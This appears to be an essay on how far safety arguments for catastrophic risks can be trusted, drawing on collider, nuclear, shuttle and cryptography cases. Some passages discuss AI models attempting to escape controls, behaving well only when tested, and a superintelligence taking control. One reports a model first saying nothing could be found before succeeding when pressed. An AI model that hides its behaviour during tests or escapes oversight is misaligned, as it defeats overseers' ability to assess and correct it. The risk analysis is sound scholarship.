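Even 95% confidence that a risk limit is met does not show how high the risk would be in the other 5% of cases. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure of an argument that the chance of an accident is one in 10 million, but thinks the chance would be one in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong.

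Barrett and colleagues (2025) knew of no standard guidelines for measuring confidence in these cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reported that the field still lacked a stable scientific consensus and that some emerging AI safety practices might undermine established ways of managing risk.

### When the event can happen only once

The rule of three requires trials of the event. If the event is the first release of a system that could permanently take control from people, there are no earlier trials, so *n* is zero and 3/*n* gives no limit. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a method with no previous uses a 50% chance of success, which reflects only our initial ignorance.

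Developers can run millions of tests on weaker systems, or on a strong system in an artificial setting where it can't do real damage. If a model completes a million test tasks without trying to escape its controls, then at 95% confidence it would try at most about three times per million similar tasks. At that rate, there could still be up to about 3,000 attempts a day on a service that handled a billion such tasks daily. The tests also don't show what a more capable system would do if it had a real chance to succeed.

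To apply the test results to the new system, we have to assume that *it is no more likely to cause a catastrophe in real use than the tested systems were in the tests*. The amount of further testing needed can depend heavily on how sure we are of an assumption like this. Zhao and colleagues considered a self-driving car that had driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident, enough to meet the 95% standard in the earlier example, before engineers replaced it with a new version. If the engineers were certain that the new version was no worse, it would need no further testing. If they were 99% sure, it would need about 19 million more miles, and if they were 80% sure, about 170 million.

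For a one-off event, further testing of the new version in the real situation isn't available. Let θ again be the prior confidence that the old system meets its goal, and let φ be the confidence that the new one is no worse. With no trials of the new system, Zhao and colleagues' formula implies that the guaranteed confidence in it can never exceed:

1 − (1 − φ)/θ

With θ at 90% and φ at 80%, the ceiling on our guaranteed confidence in the new system is 78%, however many clean trials the old system has completed. If φ is 50%, the ceiling is 44%. Even if we were certain about the old system, the ceiling could not exceed φ.

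A later study, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), found a similar ceiling when the new setting did allow some trials. It calculated the confidence in a self-driving car after 200 failure-free trials in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free trials from the old setting raised that confidence only from 84% to about 90%, and more old trials could not raise it further. The ceiling depended on the prior assumptions.

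For superintelligence, φ would have to come from an argument that greater ability and a real opportunity don't make a catastrophe more likely. There are reasons to doubt this. A weaker system may behave safely only because it can't do otherwise, and a stronger one may notice that it has nothing to gain from misbehaving in a test. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI models may behave differently when tested. A system that behaves well only during tests could produce the same billion clean results as a safe one. Developers might try to raise φ with formal proofs or a staged release, but each relies on its own assumptions about how the system will behave outside the conditions they have examined.

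## The chance that the risk assessment itself is wrong

When experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should adopt such a figure as it stands, because even a careful argument may have far more than a one in a billion chance of containing a serious flaw. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then:

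P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The experts supply only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe given that their argument is sound. Readers have to judge for themselves the chance that it is flawed, P(not A), and the chance of catastrophe if it is, P(X|not A).

Suppose a reader puts both of these at one in 1,000. Their product is one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the experts' figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possible flaw. Even if the experts refined the same argument until it gave a risk of one in a trillion, or zero, the total would barely change.

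The adjustment matters mainly for very small estimates of very large harms. If the experts had put the chance at 10%, adjusting for the same doubts would have changed it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. For a smaller harm, such as a house fire, an extra one in a million chance is too small to be worth analysing.

Ord and colleagues used journal retraction rates to estimate roughly how often arguments are flawed. One study of a medical database found a rate of about one in 16,000, but estimated that it would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Some retractions are for misconduct, and physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers. But many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws.

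### Theory, model and calculation

To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start with a theory of gravity, use it to build a model from the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and then calculate the chance of an impact. The theory may be inadequate, the model may omit a planet whose pull matters, or someone may slip in the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

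P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Here T and M mean that the theory and the model are accurate enough for the purpose, and C means that the calculations are correct. If the three probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 99.7%, the argument has about a 1.4% chance of being flawed, 14 times the figure in the first example.

Ord and colleagues give error rates only for calculations. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying that may not have affected the conclusions. Audits they cite found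 errors in about 88% of spreadsheets.

For models and theories, Ord and colleagues give historical examples rather than an error rate. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within. These examples show that each kind of error happens, but calculating how often would also require counting the estimates that turned out to be right.

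### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues on the American atomic bomb project whether an explosion might set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at extreme temperatures nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction might spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, checked the idea. He recalled in a 1991 interview that he had found it "incredibly unlikely" (Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

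Emil Konopinski, Teller and another colleague gave a fuller calculation in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy that would escape as radiation, and made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen reacts. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, says the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature, which was far hotter than any bomb they were considering could produce.

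The report also acknowledged that its argument might be wrong. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), the report mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

In the early 1950s Gregory Breit's group redid the analysis of atmospheric ignition from first principles and reached essentially the same conclusion. In 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory repeated it with measured reaction rates, which it deliberately exaggerated, in most cases by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reports that in a simulated 375-megaton explosion the reactions in the air quickly died out after adding less than 2.5%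 to the bomb's energy. He called ignition "completely impossible". These calculations weren't fully independent, because they all relied on radiation to carry energy away, but the 1975 study replaced the guesses in the original with measurements.

The best-known number from this episode is a limit of three in a million, attributed to Arthur Compton, Robert Oppenheimer's superior on the project. It comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in March 1959. As Kent summarises it, Compton said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above this limit, but that calculation had put it slightly lower.

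Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could have derived a figure of about three in a million. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had said in 1991 that Compton never saw the calculations. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton regarded that risk as borderline acceptable in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, it amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

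Even that inference is doubtful. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending humanity, which suggests he would have accepted no risk at all. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller and appears to be a mistake. The number is therefore a second-hand report of what one official might have tolerated, and nobody is known to have calculated it. AI researchers have since named a measure of risk the "Compton constant".

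### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 similar fears arose about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory had built to smash gold nuclei together. Some people thought it might create a black hole, or shift empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical clumps of "strange matter" that might convert everything they touched into more strange matter.

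The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review these scenarios. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had already said publicly that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible", according to the legal scholar Eric Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, argues that a strangelet disaster would require four conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, the collider would have to be able to make small lumps of it, and those lumps would have to last long enough to do harm and carry a negative charge, so that they attracted ordinary nuclei. The panel thought each condition unlikely.

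The panel also looked at natural collisions. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the surface of the Moon without destroying it. To estimate the danger to empty space, the panel compared about 10⁴⁷ similar collisions in the observable past with the 200 billion planned at RHIC, and put the risk at no more than 2 in 10³⁶.

The evidence about strangelets was weaker because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon would produce a fast-moving strangelet, which might break up before it did any harm. A head-on collision at RHIC could produce one almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could make the evidence from the Moon irrelevant, but they considered the theoretical arguments strong enough without it.

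Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used the rate at which stars explode to argue that RHIC had at most a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is 150,000 times that bound.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that colliders are safe because natural collisions haven't destroyed the Earth. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, a tighter bound than the earlier one. Reviewers of the safety case had missed a real error, but correcting it didn't reveal a danger.

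### Kent's objection to the acceptable-risk figures

Kent mainly objected to how large a risk the physicists considered small. With six billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel had said that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". That bound allows 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent complained, the panel removed the phrase, recalculated the bound as one in 100,000, and said it wasn't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval based on the revised report.

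These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk could be zero. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. Kent replied that anyone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk were that high. The panel's bounds also had only about 63% confidence. They allowed for one expected strangelet disaster over the Moon's whole history, which would still have left the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. By the rule of three, bounds with 95% confidence would be three times higher.

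Kent started from a British standard for nuclear waste that ruled out a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaling this to the world's population gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, or one in 10²² if future generations count too. It's hard to see how any safety report could show that a risk is below either limit. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were only one in a million, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a billion to meet the looser limit.

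### The Large Hadron Collider

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, changed several times before the machine started in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces the changes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black holes would evaporate almost immediately through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis.

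Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published that analysis in 2008, and built it so that each part would still protect the conclusion if the previous one failed:

- Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay very quickly.
- Cosmic rays would make stable black holes too. Those could be harmless while the collider's were dangerous only if black holes quickly shed their electric charge, which is hard to reconcile with their not decaying.
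- Even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but wrote that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues praised their use of several arguments but didn't think it settled the matter. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and 6.5 billion people are alive, then the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no reason to assume a figure that low without a further argument.

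The LHC has since run without causing a catastrophe. This does little to settle the dispute, because that outcome would have been almost certain even if the risk had been one in 100,000.

### How a court could weigh the arguments

A judge asked to stop such an experiment would normally rely on expert estimates of the risk, but Johnson points out that the people best qualified to make them often work on the experiment or know those who do. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and all five members of its 2008 safety group worked in its theory division. The estimates may also depend on facts that the experiment is meant to discover. In Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a stable black hole would take billions of years to threaten the Earth if space and time have nine or more dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years if they have five.

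Johnson suggests that judges ask whether the assessors' careers depend on the answer and how many judgement calls the argument requires, since a long and complex argument leaves more room for bias. Judges can also compare what scientists say about the risk with what they say in other contexts. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, considered the LHC's risk negligible, but when she wrote about the financial crisis, she said that experts have conflicts of interest and that unlikely events deserve attention if they could do enough damage.

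These tests would raise some concerns about CERN. Its chief scientific officer said that officials were told to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small, and John Ellis, who worked on a safety report, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". But Ellis also said that the evidence from cosmic rays answered every new worry. A biased assessor can still be right, so signs of bias are a reason to raise P(not A) but give little information about P(X|not A).

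Johnson mostly leaves out the second quantity, the chance of disaster if the assessment is flawed. He uses error rates from medical and scientific journals to suggest that the chance of a flaw in the LHC assessment is between one in 100 and one in ten, and treats this as roughly the ceiling on the risk. The ceiling is correct, but it is little help to a judge because most flaws in a safety report wouldn't lead to disaster. No court has tried his method on the LHC. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) found that no lawsuit had got past the question of whether the court had jurisdiction.

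### How far independent arguments help

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the risk if it can succeed where the first one fails. Suppose each argument has a one in 100 chance of failing, and there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe if they all fail. With a single argument, the risk is one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, each further argument makes the risk 100 times smaller, so four arguments reduce it to one in a billion.

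Now suppose that a tenth of each argument's failures come from a shared cause that makes all the arguments fail together, such as a mistaken theory they all rely on. This cause has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring and leads to catastrophe one time in ten, so the total risk can't fall below one in 10,000.

| Number of arguments | Risk if all failures are independent | Risk if a tenth of failures are shared |
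|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

Arguments after the second add almost nothing. To reduce the risk to one in a million, the assessors would have to ensure that no more than about one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause. The one-in-ten figure may also be too low once several arguments have failed together, because that would suggest that physicists had misunderstood something basic.

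The theoretical arguments about strangelets that Jaffe and colleagues called independent all concern a form of matter that nobody has observed. Kent points out that the evidence from cosmic rays isn't independent of the theory either, because physicists need theoretical assumptions to infer a bound on the risk at RHIC from the Moon's survival. Giddings and Mangano's three arguments had the same two authors, and Mangano also sat on the CERN group that relied on those arguments.

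Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and a "red team" argue that the experiment is dangerous. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. A red team can catch mistakes that come from wanting the experiment to go ahead, but its members may hold the same mistaken theory as everyone else in the field. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, calls even a one in a million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

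### Objections and replies

An error in a risk assessment could mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this, but reply that an estimate of one in a billion could rise far more than it could fall. Suppose that in their first example, half of the possible flaws would mean that the risk was zero and the other half that it was one in 1,000. The total risk would still be about one in two million, 500 times the experts' figure.

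A harder objection to answer is that P(X|not A) may itself be minute, since a mistake in a safety report doesn't make a collider dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues likewise wrote that the ways around the evidence from the Moon, even if valid, "would not make dangerous strangelet production at RHIC more likely". The answer depends almost entirely on this probability. If the LHC argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster followed one time in ten, the expected deaths would be 65,000. If disaster followed one time in a million, they would be 0.65.

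Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to use a very small P(X|not A) has to argue for it. One could say, for instance, that each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being true, so the chance that all four are true is at most 1 in 100 million. But this argument might also be flawed, and it assumes that the conditions are independent. The critics must also make sure that the two probabilities refer to the same flaws. Someone who counts every rounding error as a flaw will get a high chance of a flaw, but must then use a very low chance that the flaw leads to disaster.

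Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper, which could be mistaken. They calculate that even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

Ord and colleagues argue that the method doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They see no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. Some physicists similarly joked that quantum mechanics gives the LHC a tiny chance of producing dragons. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the LHC's critics feared a specific process described in published physics. The reply from Ord and colleagues also requires someone to decide which dangers are plausible, and in 1999 physicists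 wrongly dismissed the idea that a collider like the LHC could make black holes.

Kent considers the related objection that very strict limits would bring science to a halt. He accepts that they might delay or prevent some experiments, but he thinks more theoretical work before RHIC started, perhaps with cautious trial runs, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a great deal. Trial runs help only if a smaller version of the experiment can reveal the danger without causing the disaster.

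## How often confident safety verdicts are overturned, and how long it takes

Nuclear power provides one of the best tests of expert risk estimates, because engineers have published estimated accident frequencies since the 1970s and reactors have run long enough to check them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compares these estimates with the record through the end of 2012, by which time the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. It counts eight commercial reactors with core damage: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. That is one for every 1,900 reactor-years, about five times the rate in the US safety goal.

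The companies that sell new reactors estimate much lower frequencies. Areva put core damage in its EPR design at one in 1.4 million reactor-years, and Westinghouse put it at one in 2 million for the AP1000. Officials at India's state nuclear company gave one in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. At the Kudankulam rate, we would expect 0.0015 accidents in the 15,247 reactor-years.

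Raju modelled accidents as independent events with a constant rate. He began by treating all rates as equally likely, updated on the number of accidents, and calculated the chance that the true rate was as low as each company's figure. For the EPR, the chance was 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ even when he counted Fukushima as a single accident, which favours the industry. When he allowed for reactors becoming up to 50 times safer as the industry gained experience, the chance rose only to about 10⁻¹¹.

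These results are weaker than they look because none of the damaged reactors was of a design whose estimate Raju tested. The accidents mainly show that older reactors were far more dangerous than the new ones are supposed to be. The cap of 50 also largely determines the result. If reactors improved fiftyfold from one accident in 2,500 reactor-years, the rate would be one in 125,000, still 11 times the EPR's figure.

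A fairer test uses an estimate from the period when the older reactors were running. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, we would expect 0.76 accidents in Raju's data, which contain six if Fukushima is counted once. The chance of six or more is about 1 in 7,000. However, the study covered American plants, which had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. The chance of at least one at the estimated rate was 17%, so American experience alone neither refutes nor confirms the estimate. Within four years of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said that it no longer considered the overall risk figures reliable.

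### Which accidents count

The observed rate depends on which accidents people count. Except for Raju's own count, the rates below come from the survey in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), which the NRC published in response to such calculations.

| Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| 11, at any reactor ever connected to the grid | 1 in 1,300 |
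| 8, at commercial reactors where fuel melted significantly | 1 in 1,900 |
| 6, after removing doubtful cases | 1 in 2,600 |
| 4, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors only | 1 in 3,600 |
| 3, with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima counted once each | About 1 in 5,000 |

Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each one contributed its own years of operation to the total. But one tsunami damaged all three, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated accidents would. Even the lowest rate in the table is twice the US goal, so the rate exceeds the goal whichever way the reactors are counted.

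The NRC's main objection is that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Siu and colleagues point out that American plants' own estimates range from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000. Plants also change over time. Assessments from the mid-1990s implied a 1% chance each year of core damage somewhere in the United States. Later ones implied 0.5%, because owners had improved their plants and analysts had improved their models.

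The objection is sound for a single plant, since an inland reactor can't be hit by a tsunami. But if other plants' records don't apply, the plant's own estimate is very hard to check. If engineers estimate one accident in 20,000 years and the true rate is one in 2,000, the plant still has a 97% chance of running for 60 years without core damage. An error of that size would normally show up only across many plants, and only if we assume they are similar enough to compare. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between world statistics and calculated risks is a useful reason to re-examine the models. They also say that published uncertainty ranges usually leave out errors in the models.

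### Why the estimates may be too low

Some risk analysts say the gap comes from comparing different things. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) summarises their argument that many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, and so should not be expected to match the total accident rate. This defends the method but does not justify quoting a partial figure as the whole risk.

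Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, identify a flaw in the usual calculation of accident frequency. Analysts multiply the rate of dangerous events by the share of time that the protections are out of action, which assumes that events are equally likely whether or not the protections are working. If a plant has an average of one such event a year and its protection is down 1% of the time, the calculation gives one accident a century. But if events are five times as likely while staff are repairing the protection, the true rate is about one in 21 years. Wortman and colleagues conclude that calculated frequencies are biased low, although a plant that schedules its repairs for quiet periods could have the opposite bias.

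Analysts' choices can also change an estimate substantially. In *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared reactors of similar type and age, counting only accidents that start inside the plant. The estimates averaged one in 400,000 for eleven Japanese reactors and one in 42,000 for American ones. Extra safety equipment installed after Fukushima explains only about a factor of two in this difference. The researchers attribute much of the rest to the data and assumptions, including lower failure rates for some components, and warn against treating a low figure as a direct measure of safety.

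The assessments may also underestimate how bad the worst accidents can be. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared calculated damage with 99 recorded nuclear events and found that very large losses were much more common than calculated. Wheatley and colleagues studied a larger set of 174 accidents and found that the rate of those costing at least $20 million fell until about the time of Chernobyl, then levelled off at two or three a year for every 1,000 plants. After 1980 the typical accident of this size cost about a quarter as much as before, but Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the total damage in the data. A fall in the number of small accidents is therefore weak evidence that large ones are under control.

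In January 2011 the World Nuclear Association declared that no Western reactor design could create a major radiological disaster, even in a severe core melt with a breached containment. The tsunami struck the Fukushima plant two months later, and the association eventually conceded that its claim did not apply to all Western designs.

Raju thinks the nuclear industry's behaviour shows less confidence than its public statements. If Kudankulam's estimated accident rate of one in 10 million per year were right, insuring a reactor up to the limit of Indian liability law would cost about 2,500 rupees (roughly $40) a year. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even partial liability. They may have had other reasons, such as a fear that a future government would ignore the limit, but at that accident rate even a far larger payout would have been cheap to insure.

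### Confident experts in other fields

NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers working on it suggested about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both figures in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), written for the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. Challenger broke up on the 25th shuttle flight, less than five years after the first. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was about 0.025% by the managers' estimate and 22% by the engineers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68, so people inside the organisation had known roughly how dangerous the shuttle was.

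The Castle Bravo explosion was nearly twice as large as its designers' highest estimate because of a mistake about lithium that went uncaught throughout the design process. The test revealed the mistake at once, but too late to protect people on nearby islands from the fallout. Physicists could have found the mistake beforehand by measuring more carefully how lithium reacts with fast neutrons, so an error first revealed by using a device may still have been discoverable earlier.

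Experts can be overconfident even when they measure something directly and publish their margin of error. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared past measurements with later, more accurate values and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941 Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4, and wrote that the value had at last settled down. The accepted value is now about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error. New methods corrected the figure by about 1950. Such errors probably last partly because experimenters look harder for mistakes when their results disagree with the accepted value.

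In medicine, a treatment based on a plausible theory can turn out to be lethal. Doctors in the 1980s gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and these drugs suppressed them. Some doctors thought it would be unethical to give patients a placebo instead. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported on a trial that did so, in which 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Researchers had stopped this part of the trial in 1989, less than four years after US regulators approved the first of the two drugs.

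Those four examples are all failures, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) comes closer because it covers every article on medical practice that a leading journal published over ten years. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found that it was no better than what it had replaced or than doing less, 138 confirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. The 40% reversal rate is probably higher than the rate across medicine, since researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt. It also includes treatments that were useless but not harmful.

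### Verdicts overturned in 2026

HAWK was a proposed digital signature standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a US government competition when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halved its key strength. An AI model found the attack in about 60 hours, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack reduced the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement, according to The Hacker News (2026).

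HAWK's designers had not been certain it was safe. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), one of them, Leo Ducas, says that they knowingly took a risk to make it efficient and that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. The competition existed to find such flaws before anyone depended on the scheme, and it did so here. But the two years of review were much weaker evidence of safety than they appeared, because the attack required only a small further step that nobody had taken.

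Anthropic's other main result shows how confidence can keep people, or machines, from looking for errors. The researchers asked the model to improve attacks on simplified versions of AES, a cipher that experts have studied for decades. At first it replied that there was nothing easy to find. After they told it to keep trying, it found an attack on one simplified version that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The main idea took a week to find, and two people then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

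An error in a mathematical proof can last a long time when the conclusion happens to be true. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof of about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Its leaders announced that it was complete in the early 1980s, but one large part remained unfinished until 2004. In 2026 AI agents took 24 days to convert the proof into a form that a computer could check, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The work exposed further errors, most of them minor. The published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, had a flaw, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true.

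Mistakes can go unnoticed even in heavily used work. The same company's software found a gap in a 1976 proof by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that one Harvard economist had taught the theorem dozens of times.

Two sources give rough error rates for mathematics papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his field. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all of them. If "a few dozen" means between 24 and 60, that is 8% to 21% of the papers, not counting any mistakes the AI missed. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 55% of them without computer-checkable code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that within about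 a month, authors had retracted three of the papers without such code because of a sign error. That is under 1%, but a month is a short time to find mistakes.

Judgements about AI safety are harder to check than proofs, which are either right or wrong. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied such judgements in *TASTE*, a test made of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. They estimated that people would choose the proposal that experts had labelled as better 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If five people each matched the labels 77% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would match about 92% of the time. But the labels are expert opinions, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't show that the experts had picked the better proposal.

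### What quiet years are worth

If errors tend to surface eventually, a regulator can become more confident in a verdict by waiting to see whether anyone overturns it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that experts are wrong to call a system safe, and that if they are wrong, someone discovers the error at a constant rate of 20% a year, or after five years on average. These figures are assumed.

An error has a chance of e^(−0.2 × 10), or 13.5%, of staying hidden for ten years. If nothing has surfaced by then, the chance that the experts are wrong is:

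(0.05 × 0.135) / (0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95) ≈ 0.7%

If a fifth of the possible errors would show only after deployment, waiting can reveal only the other four-fifths. The chance that an error exists and stays hidden for *t* years is then *q* = 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.2*t*)). If no error has been found by that time, the chance that the experts are wrong is *q*/(*q* + 0.95), which is 1.6% after ten years and never falls below about 1%.

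| Quiet years | All errors can surface, 20% a year | All errors can surface, 10% a year | A fifth show only on deployment, the rest surface at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 50 | Under 0.001% | 0.04% | 1.0% |

Under Ord and colleagues' formula, the remaining 1% chance of error would mean a 0.1% risk of disaster, or 8 million expected deaths, if one in ten wrong verdicts led to disaster.

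The assumed discovery rate of 20% a year may be too optimistic. Birge's value for the speed of light lasted about nine years, and the gap in Aumann's proof lasted 50. If errors took 50 years to surface on average, ten years without finding one would reduce a 5% chance of error only to 4.1%. Known cases also make discovery look faster than it is, because they exclude errors that are still hidden.

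The rate also depends on how hard people look for errors. A safety argument that survives ten years of attack by researchers paid to find its flaws provides much more reassurance than one that everyone has considered settled for that long. AI could speed up the search. If it raised the discovery rate fivefold, two years would provide as much reassurance as ten did before. But it would not lower the 1% floor unless it also revealed some of the errors that would otherwise appear only on deployment.

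For superintelligence, that hidden share could be large, because a system that behaved well only during tests would show no fault in its behaviour during years of waiting, though researchers might still find evidence inside it. Waiting would also be informative only if the experts kept judging the same design. If developers replaced it every year, the quiet years would mostly be evidence about systems that nobody planned to deploy.

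### Licences that can be withdrawn

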